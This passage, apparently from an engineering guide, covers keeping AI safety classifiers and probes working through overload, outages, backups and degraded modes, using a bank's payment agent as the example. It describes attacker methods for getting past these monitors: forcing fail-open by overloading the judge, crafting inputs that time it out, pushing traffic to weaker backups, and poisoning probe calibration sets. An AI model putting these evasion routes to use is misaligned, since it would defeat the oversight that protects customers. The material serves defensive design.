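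Google also uses a retry budget, which limits retries to a share of a client's requests. If nearly every request fails, three attempts each would almost triple the load, while a 10% budget keeps the increase to about 10%. An AWS article on overload describes a token-based version, in which each retry uses up a token and each successful response restores a fraction of one, such as a tenth. When the classifier is healthy, the gateway can retry the occasional failure. During an outage, the gateway gets no tokens back and soon stops retrying, but it still tries every new request once. The drawback is that some honest users whose only attempt fails would have got a verdict on a second.

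With exponential backoff, a client waits longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four, up to a maximum. If many clients fail at the same moment, they will also retry together unless each adds a random delay, known as jitter.

An 800-millisecond deadline leaves little time for backoff, but held payments can be checked later. If the judge is down for 43 minutes while the bank receives 100 payments a minute, 4,300 will be waiting when the judge recovers. Submitting them all at once could overload the judge again. Spreading them randomly over half an hour would add about 2.4 checks a second, but some customers would wait up to 30 minutes longer.

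### Cancelling abandoned work

When a gateway stops waiting for a check, the classifier may continue working on it. Yanacek recommends telling the service how long the caller will wait, so that it can discard a request whose time has run out. The service should look at the time remaining whenever it takes a request from the queue, before doing any computationally intensive work.

A judge that writes out its reasoning should also be able to stop partway. In Zhou and colleagues' shared-judge test, cancelling the 12-minute check after 30 seconds would have freed the judge for the other agents, although that check would still have had no verdict.

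During overload, some services process the newest request first because its caller is more likely to still be waiting. This produces more usable verdicts in total, but the honest users who have waited longest are the most likely to get none.

### When overload outlasts its cause

Retries and abandoned work can keep a service overloaded after the original problem has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) defines this kind of failure, called a metastable failure, as a lasting overload in which the system completes very little useful work. A trigger causes the overload, and a feedback loop sustains it.

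In an example from Huang and colleagues, a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other software cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to fail, clients retry, and the load rises to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but clients still send 1,400 requests a second. Many fail, so the retries continue. Brooker (2021) describes a service in this condition as running but broken.

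Huang and colleagues studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations, mostly from public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. Where a report gave the duration, the most common range was 4 to 10 hours. Most of these incidents were serious enough to publish, so typical failures may be shorter.

This means an attacker may need to overload a safety gateway's classifier only briefly. If the failure then sustains itself and the gateway fails open, requests keep passing through unchecked after the attacker's traffic stops. A gateway that fails closed can also create a feedback loop, because users and agents may retry the requests it blocks.

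Huang and colleagues also give a condition under which a service always recovers once the trigger is gone. Its normal load must be below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the work. Applied to the classifier service from the earlier queue example, which can complete 100 checks a second, the condition gives these limits:

| Retry policy | Most work per original check | Always recovers if normal load is below |
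|---|---|---|
| No retries | 1 | 100 a second |
| Retries limited to 10% of requests | 1.1 | 91 a second |
| One retry | 2 | 50 a second |
| Two retries | 3 | 33 a second |
| Three tries at each of three layers | 27 | 3.7 a second |

The limits assume that a failed call uses as much capacity as a successful one, and that overload doesn't make the service less efficient. A service above its limit can keep working, but a large enough trigger could leave it stuck in overload. At 95 checks a second, this may happen without a trigger. In the earlier queue example, 8% of checks time out at that load, and retrying each one once adds about eight calls a second, which takes the total above capacity.

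To recover, operators usually have to reduce the load well below its normal level. Google describes a service that could handle 10,000 requests a second before its servers began crashing. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can restart, so most legitimate users get errors until those servers are running again.

Testing alone may not reveal the problem. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues argue that there are too many combinations of settings and conditions to try them all, and propose using queueing models and simulations to find the ones worth testing.

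### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops the gateway from sending more work to a classifier that is already failing. It has three states:

- Closed: the gateway sends every check to the classifier and counts failures and slow replies.
- Open: the failures have passed a threshold, so the gateway makes no calls for a set time.
- Half-open: the time has passed, so the gateway sends a small share of checks. If they succeed, the breaker closes. If not, it opens again.

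An open circuit breaker gives the classifier time to recover and keeps the gateway from holding connections that will time out, but every request that arrives while it is open gets no verdict. In a fail-open gateway that receives 200 requests a second, a breaker that stays open for 30 seconds lets 6,000 requests through unchecked.

If the classifier was completely down, those requests would have gone unchecked anyway. The breaker does more harm when only some checks are failing. Suppose it opens when 5% of checks fail, which is ten a second. Over 30 seconds, 300 requests would have gone unchecked without the breaker. The open breaker raises that to 6,000 because it also skips the checks that would have succeeded.

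One customer whose documents always time out could cause that 5%, by accident or on purpose, and remove the check for everyone else. If the same customer's documents are among the test requests in the half-open state, the breaker may keep reopening.

The AWS article advises against using one breaker for a whole service. Amazon uses a separate breaker for each part of a service that can fail independently, such as one group of machines or one customer, and tests the thresholds so that one client can't trip the breaker for everyone. A gateway could have a breaker for each customer and another for each pool of classifier machines. A customer who tripped their own breaker would lose access to the classifier, while everyone else's requests still got verdicts. If a whole pool failed, only the customers assigned to that pool would lose verdicts.

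To stay safe while a circuit breaker is open, the gateway should record "no verdict", as it does for a timeout, and hold or block risky actions such as payments while letting harmless functions continue.

Narrow breakers still affect honest users. A customer with unusually long invoices may repeatedly be unable to send payments through the agent, and someone who makes one request a week produces too little data for a reliable threshold. Amazon also warns that breakers are hard to test and can delay recovery. A retry budget is often a better first choice for a safety gateway, because it reduces load without blocking first attempts.

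### Limiting the work in one check

Yanacek finds it easier to control admission when the maximum work per request is known. An operator can use a judge's timeout to set its token limits. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 100 a second. With limits of 5,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, processing takes at most 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 seconds. A two-second timeout then leaves half a second for the network and the queue. These speeds are invented, and an operator would have to measure the real ones under load.

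Customers with documents over the input limit have to shorten them, split them or wait for a person to review them. Splitting is risky because harmful text that spans two pieces may look harmless in each. The output limit leaves the judge less room to reason about complicated cases, so it may decide more of them wrongly or stop before reaching a verdict. The gateway could ask for the verdict before the explanation, but then the reasoning can't improve the verdict.

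### Quotas and separate pools

A quota for each customer keeps one sender from using all the capacity. Google found that requests per second was a poor measure for quotas because requests use different amounts of resources, and those amounts change over time. It sets quotas in seconds of processor time. The bank could allow each customer 600 pages of checking an hour, which covers 600 one-page messages or twelve 50-page documents. Because the judge's output is unpredictable, the gateway could reserve the maximum processing time before each of its checks and return any unused time.

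Google's quotas can add up to more than the total capacity. In its example, there are 10,000 processors, but the four largest customers are allowed to use 13,000 between them. This works because customers are unlikely to reach their limits at the same time, but an attacker with several accounts could use up all their quotas at once. Google also suggests limiting each client to 25% of a server's threads, but four clients at that limit could still use every thread.

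The bank can guard against this with a shared limit for new or unverified accounts. Honest new customers then compete with any attacker for the capacity under that limit, and an honest business with a sudden rush of invoices may exhaust its own quota.

Separate pools of machines give stronger protection. If payments and drafts use different pools, a flood of long drafts can't delay a payment check. The bank could also use separate pools for its overnight batch jobs and live customer requests.

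Splitting capacity into separate pools uses the machines less efficiently. In the earlier queue model, a service that can complete 100 checks a second and receives 80 has a timeout rate of 0.005%. If it is split into two pools that each complete 50 and receive 40, the rate rises to about 0.7%, because neither pool can use the other's spare capacity. To restore the original rate, each pool needs a capacity of 60 checks a second, or 20% more in total. If the bank doesn't buy the extra capacity, protecting honest customers during an attack means that more of their checks time out on ordinary days.

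### Refusing requests before the model runs

Load shedding means refusing some requests early so that the rest finish in time. In the queue example, when 120 requests arrive each second, nearly all checks soon time out. If the operator admits only 90 a second, a quarter of the requests are refused immediately, but fewer than 1% of those admitted time out.

Refusing a prompt at the gateway, before the main model runs, is safer than letting the classifier refuse the check. If the classifier refuses, a gateway that fails open lets the request through unchecked. Refusing the prompt earlier leaves no answer or tool call to check, so nothing goes through whether the gateway fails open or closed. It also saves the compute needed to run the main model.

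The gateway can refuse less important work first. Google labels requests with one of four levels of importance and rejects the lowest levels before the others. Yanacek adds that a service should favour requests that finish work already under way. For the bank, that means checking a payment in a current session before admitting a new session. The gateway should assign the levels itself, because an attacker who could choose them would pick the highest.

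A fixed limit on prompts may still admit too much work. Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* warns that limiting traffic only at the entrance can shift the overload to another part of the system. According to *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, the classifier is a likely place for this overload because teams often give guard models only a fraction of the main model's capacity.

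Alternatively, the gateway can admit only as many prompts as the classifier can currently handle. Suppose the classifier can complete 100 checks a second, the bank wants to use at most 80, and a typical prompt leads to four checks. The gateway should then admit 20 prompts a second. If half the classifier machines fail, it should admit 10. AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020) summarizes the general approach as "putting the smaller service in control".

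Planning capacity for an average of four checks per session isn't enough for agents, because one session may need 20. A safer gateway would reserve classifier capacity for each further step before the main model takes it, and pause the session if none is available. During a shortage, honest users would see agents stop halfway through a task.

The product may also refuse new sessions while the main model has plenty of spare capacity. An attacker who overloads the classifier can still slow the whole product, so the bank needs the quotas as well.

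## Backup classifiers and local checks

Even with sensible timeouts and spare capacity, a classifier service will sometimes fail, so a gateway may need a second source of verdicts. The bank could run another copy of its judge, use a different classifier, buy one from another provider, or run a check inside the gateway or the main model. It could also ask staff to approve payments, although this would be much slower.

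### Which failures each backup survives

| Backup | Failures it survives | Failures that can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the judge in the same region | A crashed machine | Regional outages, expired credentials, faulty updates, inputs that take too long to check |
| A copy in another region | A crashed machine or a regional outage | Expired credentials, faulty updates, slow inputs |
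| A different classifier from the same provider | A faulty model update, or an input that slows only one of the models | Provider-wide outages, account quotas, expired credentials |
| A classifier from another provider | An outage, quota refusal or account problem at the first provider | Faults in the gateway, inputs that slow both |
| Fixed rules or a small classifier inside the gateway | Any network or provider failure | Faults and overload on the gateway machine |
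| A probe that reads the main model's activations | Any failure of the separate classifier service | Outages and updates of the main model |

Copies of one classifier have the same parameters, so a document that makes one copy reason past its timeout will probably make the others time out too. Copies help with overload only if they have enough spare capacity to take on each other's traffic. If two copies each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other receives 120% of what it can handle.

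A backup also has to respond before the deadline. The bank's two-second limit leaves no time to call a second judge after the first has timed out. The bank could call both judges at once, which would double the computation. Or the gateway could stop waiting for the judge after 1.8 seconds, which leaves enough time for a 60-millisecond classifier.

### Failures with a shared cause

If two services are each down 0.1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once one millionth of the time, or about 2.6 seconds in a 30-day month.

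A common-cause failure is one event that disables several components meant to back each other up. Engineers who assess nuclear plants have modelled such failures since the 1970s because these failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. In the simplest model, described in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a shared cause stops every component in the group. If each of two services is down a fraction *q* of the time, and a fraction β of that downtime has a shared cause, both are down at once for about β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)² of the time.

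| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both services down | Per 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.6 seconds |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 28 seconds |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 4.4 minutes |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 22 minutes |
| 80% | 1 in 1,250 | 35 minutes |

At 10%, the result is about a hundred times worse than for independent services, and coincidental failures account for less than 1% of it. A third service would hardly help if the same cause stopped all three, so the bank would gain more by removing shared causes.

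Few operators know their own β. Anthropic's API had an outage on 83% of the days when its chat service did, which suggests that β can be high for two services from one provider. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for groups of components with a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. An operator can examine a pair of classifiers in the same way:

- Two providers may rent computers in the same cloud region, so the operator should ask each where its service runs.
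- Two access keys created on the same day may expire on the same day. Staggering the expiry dates prevents this.
- A single configuration change can give the gateway the wrong address or timeout for both classifiers. The operator can change one, wait a day, and then change the other.
- Two products with different names may use the same underlying model, and so have the same weaknesses.
- A long document can slow any language model. A backup with a fixed maximum processing time is less exposed to this.

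An average β is a poor guide to the risk from a deliberate attack. If an attacker has a document that makes both judges time out, the chance of losing both verdicts on that document is close to 100%, even if the two services almost never fail together by accident.

### Forcing a switch to a weaker classifier

A backup is often less accurate than the classifier it replaces. This matters little when outages are accidental. Suppose the main classifier misses 5% of fraudulent payments and the backup misses 30%. If the backup handles 0.1% of payments, the overall miss rate rises only from 5% to 5.025%. But an attacker who can disable the main classifier can send every fraudulent payment through the backup, which makes each one six times as likely to get through.

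The backup's published accuracy may not apply to the requests it will receive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured how often classifiers missed requests for help with cyberattacks. The long test prompts combined such a request with enough computer code to approach the model's limit of about a million tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
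|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| A simple probe that averages over the whole prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| The probe the researchers selected | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Flash Lite looks like a reasonable backup for Flash on short prompts, but on long ones it misses nine times as many attacks. Long prompts are also more likely to make the first classifier time out, so the backup would probably receive the requests it handles worst.

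An operator should therefore test the backup on requests for which the first classifier gave no verdict, and on test attacks similar to those requests in length and format. The test attacks are necessary because ordinary traffic contains too few attacks to measure a miss rate. Even if the backup blocks all 300 attacks in a representative sample, its true miss rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

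The operator can also limit what the backup may approve. The table below uses the earlier 43-minute outage, with 4,300 honest payments. Each fraudulent payment that gets through loses £300, and each honest payment blocked costs £2. The backup misses 30% of fraud and blocks 2% of honest payments. A fifth of honest payments and all fraudulent ones go to new payees.

| Policy while the judge is down | Cost of an accident | Cost if an attacker sends 230 fraudulent payments |
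|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | About £130 | About £69,000 |
| Block everything | About £8,600 | About £8,600 |
| Let the backup decide every payment | About £210 | About £20,900 |
| Let the backup decide payments to existing payees, and block the rest | About £1,900 | About £1,900 |

With these invented figures, using the backup for all payments is almost the cheapest choice when the judge fails by accident, but it costs more than blocking everything when an attacker disables the judge. Using the backup only for low-risk payments costs more in an accident, but the attacker gains nothing by disabling the judge. This holds only if the attacker can't make a payment look low-risk. If a fraudster could add a payee the day before, the rule would need to require a longer history with that payee.

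### Requiring both verdicts or accepting either

The gateway can also run two classifiers on every request. Suppose each is unavailable 0.1% of the time, misses 10% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones, with outages and errors independent between the two.

| Rule | Time without enough verdicts | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked by a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must allow | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
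| The first verdict to arrive decides | 0.0001% | 10% | 1% |
| Both must allow if both answer; otherwise one decides | 0.0001% | 1%, or 10% when one is missing | 2%, or 1% when one is missing |

Requiring verdicts from both classifiers improves detection but roughly doubles the time without a complete result, from 43 to 86 minutes a month. Accepting the first verdict almost eliminates that time but loses the extra detection. If one classifier is a small model and the other a slow judge, the small model will nearly always answer first, so the judge's verdict will almost never be used.

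The third rule works well when a classifier fails by accident, but an attacker who disables one classifier raises the miss rate tenfold. The bank could require verdicts from both classifiers for payments to new payees and use the third rule for drafts.

The 1% miss rate holds only if the classifiers' misses are independent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the general formula. If the classifiers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of requests and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)). If each misses 10% and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 5.5%, so the second classifier catches fewer than half of the first one's misses.

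Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, mainly on an older open model, and couldn't show that any pair had usefully different weaknesses. The full set also refused more harmless prompts than expected from tests of the individual safeguards. By contrast, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did. The two studies used different models, attacks and measures, so an operator can't assume that either result applies to another pair of safeguards.

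### Amazon's case against fallback

Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues that a backup can make an outage worse. It distinguishes failover, which repeats the work on another copy, from fallback, which uses a different mechanism. Switching to a second copy of the judge is failover, while switching to a small classifier is fallback.

Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. Failures across many machines are hard to reproduce in tests, so a faulty fallback may go unnoticed for months or years. It can also fail when needed, or put a sudden load on another system. A fallback usually has some disadvantage too, since otherwise the company would use it all the time. Amazon has generally got better results from making the main system more reliable.

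An outage of Amazon's shop around 2001 shows the danger. Each web server displayed shipping speeds from its own cache of recent answers and queried the main database if the cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every server queried the database. The database locked up and took down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped too.

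The bank could repeat this mistake if its backup classifier also screened card payments. If the judge failed, all of the agent's checks would move to the backup, which could overload it and stop card payments too. A separate pool of machines for each use would prevent that.

Where possible, Amazon's cloud services let the calling program handle the error, for example by retrying. Amazon also suggests turning the fallback into a failover by running both systems continuously and treating both answers as valid. A service might, for example, choose randomly between them. That is risky if one classifier is weaker, because an attacker would sometimes face the weaker one without having to disable anything.

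It is safer for a gateway to run the backup on every request but still require the judge's approval whenever the judge is available. The backup then gets no extra load when the judge fails, and engineers discover most of its faults during normal operation. For the bank, running a 60-millisecond classifier alongside a 1.5-second judge would add no delay and little cost. A second judge would be much more expensive.

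This answers Amazon's objections about hidden faults and sudden load. But the backup is weaker, so the bank still needs to restrict what the backup can approve alone.

### Checks inside the gateway

Amazon also recommends sending data to machines before they need it. AWS gives its virtual servers access credentials that last for many hours, so the servers keep working if the delivery system fails. An operator can similarly put fixed rules and a small classifier on each gateway machine, so the machine can run checks without a network call.

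*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the delay from an external guard as its computing time plus network travel time. It cites computing times of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models, so the network may account for most of the delay with a fast guard and very little with a slow one. Moving a slow guard into the gateway would remove some causes of outages, but the guard would still be slow.

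Small guards can be quick under at least moderate load. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one that writes a single token, allow or block. As traffic rose from 5 to 50 requests a second on one accelerator chip, its median response time stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds, and its 90th percentile between 57 and 61. These times exclude network delay. They are more informative than timings of one request at a time, but they don't show what happens when the chip reaches its limit.

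Some guards don't need a graphics processor. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) checks prompts on an ordinary processor and a small neural-network chip before the main model reads them. It could keep working when a remote classifier is down, but a check on prompts can't replace one on tool calls.

Fixed rules are the most dependable local check if they run independently of the judge. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a sample program for moderating content, a language model classifies a message and fixed rules can then change the result to "block". In one example, the model classifies a promotional message as safe, but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address. The rules run only after the model has replied, so they don't run if it gives no verdict.

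Running the rules first would fix that, but Temporal's rules can only block. To keep some work going during an outage, the bank would also need rules that allow specific actions, such as a payment of up to £50 to a company the customer has paid before.

A check that runs as part of the gateway program usually stops when the gateway stops, so a crash can't let requests through unchecked. If the check runs as a separate program on the same machine, it can crash alone, so the gateway still needs a failure policy.

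### Checks that read the main model's activations

A language model produces large sets of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it reads and writes. A probe is a small classifier that checks these activations for signs of harm. Because the main model has already computed the activations, a probe needs very little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

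Like Fable 5's cyber safeguards, the system in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* sends whatever its probe flags to a separate classifier. Anthropic's system then combines the two scores. The company paid people to attack this system and three others. The table shows how many attacks got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

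| System | Computing cost, with the older system at 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a separate classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

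The cost reduction is large and clear. The weakness counts for the newer systems are too small to show that the one with the probe is safer than the other two, but it doesn't appear to be much worse.

About 5.5% of traffic still went to the separate classifier, so this design still needs a failure policy. If 4,300 requests arrived during an outage and the gateway blocked those that needed the classifier, it would block about 240.

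However, an attacker can raise that percentage. Suppose a product handles 1,000 exchanges a second, of which 55 go to a separate classifier that can check 80 a second. If an attacker adds 30 exchanges a second that the probe flags, total traffic rises by only 3%, but the classifier receives 85 exchanges a second and is overloaded. The operator should limit how many flagged exchanges each account can send.

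The probe could also make the decision alone for low-risk requests. Cunningham and colleagues tested their best probe on about 7,000 recorded attacks and found that about 1.4% got past it, almost as few as got past the separate classifier. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifier did.

At Google, Kramár and colleagues similarly found that their selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Using the probe and sending 8% of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either check alone, although the uncertainty was large. Their work informed the probes Google uses in public versions of Gemini.

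A probe can still fail against an attacker who adapts harmful prompts to avoid it. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, one probe distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well but blocked none of the adapted prompts.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) points out that a probe avoids extra model runs only if the main model has already processed the text and the system has kept the activations. Otherwise the check requires another model run, which raised the time for a check from 4 to 26 milliseconds in *Harmful Intent*.

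A bank that uses another company's model usually can't read its activations. The bank could instead have its own copy of an open model reread each conversation, and apply a probe to the copy's activations. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They changed the wording or format of a conversation and had the same model read it again. Monitors trained on these rereadings predicted the model's original behaviour almost as well as monitors with access to the original run. The best scored within 0.014 of the monitors with that access, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

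However, the study tested whether a hint or planted instruction had changed a model's answer, not whether a request was harmful, and it didn't use a different model for the rereading. A rereading service would also be a separate service with its own outages.

A probe built into the main model stops working when that model goes down, but the model then produces no new answers or tool calls to check.

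Updates are more dangerous, because a new version of the main model can change the probe's behaviour without causing an outage. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the underlying models. The share flagged at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a test of the ranking alone would have missed the change.

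Resetting the threshold using a stored set of harmless prompts corrected the false-alarm rate in all nine cases of the study's first phase. An operator can do this before releasing each update, but must protect the stored prompts from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with carefully chosen harmful ones, the reset probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

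## Degraded modes and how to test them

If the judge and its backups are all unavailable, the bank's agent can still do some useful work, as long as the bank has decided in advance what that work is. A degraded mode is a defined, announced state with reduced functions that the gateway enters when a safety check is unavailable. For example, when a traffic light controller detects conflicting signals, it switches the whole junction to flashing lights, so traffic moves slowly but no driver gets a false green.

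### Three states for the bank's agent

A degraded mode needs a trigger, a list of permitted actions, a notice to users, a time limit and conditions for returning to normal operation. The table lists these for the bank's agent, whose judge normally checks 100 payments a minute. The thresholds are illustrative.

| | Normal | Restricted | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | All required checks are working | The judge gives no verdict on 5 of the last 100 payments | The fixed rules or the audit log fail, or restricted mode reaches its time limit |
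| Questions | The agent answers them | Fixed help pages | A static page with a phone number |
| Card freezes | Allowed by a fixed rule | Allowed by the same rule | By phone only |
| Account lookups | Allowed by a fixed rule | Refused | Refused |
| Drafts | Shown after a check | Saved for later review | Refused |
| Payments | Sent if the judge allows them | Refused | Refused |
| Notice to customers | None | "The assistant can't make payments right now. You can pay in the app." | "The assistant is unavailable. Please use the app or call us." |
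| Time limit | None | Four hours | None |
| Return | Not applicable | At most 5 missing verdicts in 1,500 test checks over 15 minutes | An engineer confirms the repair, and the agent restarts in restricted mode |

The restricted state is stricter than a judge failure alone requires, since the small classifier that checks drafts may still be working. But three checks can fail in seven combinations, and one cautious mode is much easier to test than seven tailored ones.

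Even in the normal state, the gateway refuses any payment without a verdict. If it let those payments through until the mode changed, and the bank took 30 seconds to detect the outage, about 50 unchecked payments would go through first. The degraded mode adds to this failure policy by warning customers before they start a payment, alerting staff and stopping the gateway from sending the judge work it can't finish.

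A healthy judge that randomly fails to return 0.1% of verdicts would miss five in the same minute about once in 25 years, so the trigger should rarely fire by chance. If the judge stops completely, the next five payments arrive within three seconds and time out two seconds later. One customer with very long invoices could also cause five timeouts, so the gateway should first restrict only that customer, and change the mode for everyone only when the missing verdicts come from several unrelated accounts.

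The bank could hold payments instead of refusing them, which usually harms customers less. But a customer who sees no payment might pay the plumber through the app, then pay again when the gateway releases the first payment. If the bank holds payments, customers need a way to cancel them, and each held payment needs a fresh check before it is sent.

An attacker can also learn from the notice that something is wrong. This matters little if there is nothing worth exploiting in the restricted state, and attackers can often detect an outage anyway. The notice doesn't need to name the failed component.

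Without a time limit, restricted mode can become permanent, and staff may start adding exceptions to it. A four-hour limit is longer than most of the provider incidents described earlier, which typically took about an hour to resolve. When the limit passes, a manager has to decide whether to extend restricted mode or leave the agent stopped.

### Sorting actions by harm

To let only obviously innocent requests through during an outage, the gateway would have to identify them without the judge that normally does so. It would have to rely on something weaker, such as a list of suspicious words, or on the agent's own model, which a planted instruction may already have influenced.

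For example, if a fraudster has changed the account number on the plumber's invoice, the customer's request still reads "pay this £240 invoice", and nothing in the wording looks suspicious.

The bank can instead sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether it could reverse them. It can assess both before any outage by looking at each tool and its limits, without interpreting individual requests.

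| Action | Worst likely harm | Can the bank undo it? | Restricted mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a fixed help page | None | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Freeze the customer's card | Declined purchases | Yes, within minutes | Allow |
| Save a draft | None until someone sends it | Yes, by deleting it | Hold |
| Show recent payments | A fraudster uses them to sound convincing on the phone | No | Refuse |
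| Send £240 to a new payee | The customer loses £240 | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | Refuse |

Anthropic used a similar scale when it graded past sessions of its coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Anthropic used a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Separate scales are useful in a degraded mode because the gateway can still look up an action's harm when it can no longer determine whether the user wanted it.

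The sorting has to account for repetition and time. One declined purchase is a nuisance, but an attacker who could freeze thousands of cards would cause serious disruption, so the bank needs to limit the total number of freezes. Time matters because a draft is easy to undo only until someone sends it.

Refusing low-risk actions also does harm. A customer who has just lost a card needs to freeze it immediately, and blocking that request because the judge is down would make theft easier. For other actions, the decision rule discussed earlier covers the trade-off between the harm of allowing them and the harm of blocking them.

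### When an attacker forces the mode

An attacker who can disable the judge can also choose when the agent enters restricted mode, so that mode must not allow any action that normal mode would block.

The gateway can't determine during an outage whether normal mode would have refused an action that normally needs the judge. The safe list therefore includes only actions that other, working checks already decide in normal mode. Card freezes qualify because the same fixed rule applies whether or not the judge is available. Drafts qualify if the gateway keeps them until a check has run.

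A backup classifier that approves small payments breaks this rule, because it will pass some payments that the judge would have blocked. The bank may still accept that risk to keep bills moving, but it should cap the total approved, for example at £50 per customer for the whole outage. An attacker then knows there is little to gain from causing an outage.

The notice sends customers to the app and the phone line, so a fraudster could also force the gateway into degraded mode to get a payment through by phone while staff are busy with the extra calls. The bank should check that both routes enforce the same rules on new payees and can handle the extra traffic.

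If the gateway treats a return to normal mode as permission to finish payments that were in progress when the mode changed, they will go out without a verdict. Each payment should need its own "allow", which applies only to that payee and amount and expires quickly.

### Returning to normal

If the system returned to normal mode as soon as one check succeeded, an attacker could make it switch modes every few seconds. Customers would see payments appear and disappear, and staff might start ignoring the alerts. Each return to normal mode would also release saved drafts for checking, which could overwhelm the classifiers again.

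A return condition that is harder to meet than the trigger prevents this. In restricted mode the judge receives no live payments, so the bank has to send it test checks, such as copies of old payments. At the usual rate of 100 a minute, this gives 1,500 results in 15 minutes. If failures are independent, a judge that misses 0.1% of verdicts would pass the "at most five" condition more than 99% of the time, while one that misses 1% would pass less than 1% of the time. A limit of zero misses would be too strict, because the healthy judge would fail about four times in five.

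The test checks should include long documents as well as short ones. Otherwise, an input that caused the outage could cause another within seconds of recovery. The gateway can also readmit customers gradually, starting with a tenth of them, while still requiring a verdict for every payment.

Because the system returns to normal mode slowly, a five-second disruption keeps payments off for at least 15 minutes, and an attacker could stop payments for a whole day by repeating it 96 times. A faster return would reduce that damage but allow more switching between modes. Limiting the degraded mode to the affected customers or machines helps more than adjusting the delay, because an attacker would then mostly restrict their own accounts.

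Staff often make temporary changes during an outage, such as adding an emergency login or raising a limit. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) includes removing such interim capabilities in the work that follows a recovery, along with assessing the restored system and re-establishing monitoring. The bank should do all three before it considers the outage over, because an emergency login left active is another bypass.

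### Human approval as a fallback

Asking a person to approve actions seems a natural substitute for a missing classifier. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, if auto mode is unavailable, Claude Code starts the session in Manual mode, where users approve actions themselves.

Anthropic describes the main weakness as approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention. In data the company published in August 2026, users approved 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all commands if nearly all of them were safe.

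The company's study of 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. A research vendor recruited professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ever ran.

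The block rates given earlier, 13.6% for testers and 89% for the classifier, correspond to 143 and 937 commands. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
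| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. On this evidence, people added little as a second check and were a poor replacement for the classifier. The share of dangerous commands they caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The size of the gap is uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also didn't report how many safe commands each side blocked in the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, in the company's earlier test on real tool calls, the full check wrongly blocked only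 0.4%, which suggests that overblocking doesn't explain the gap.

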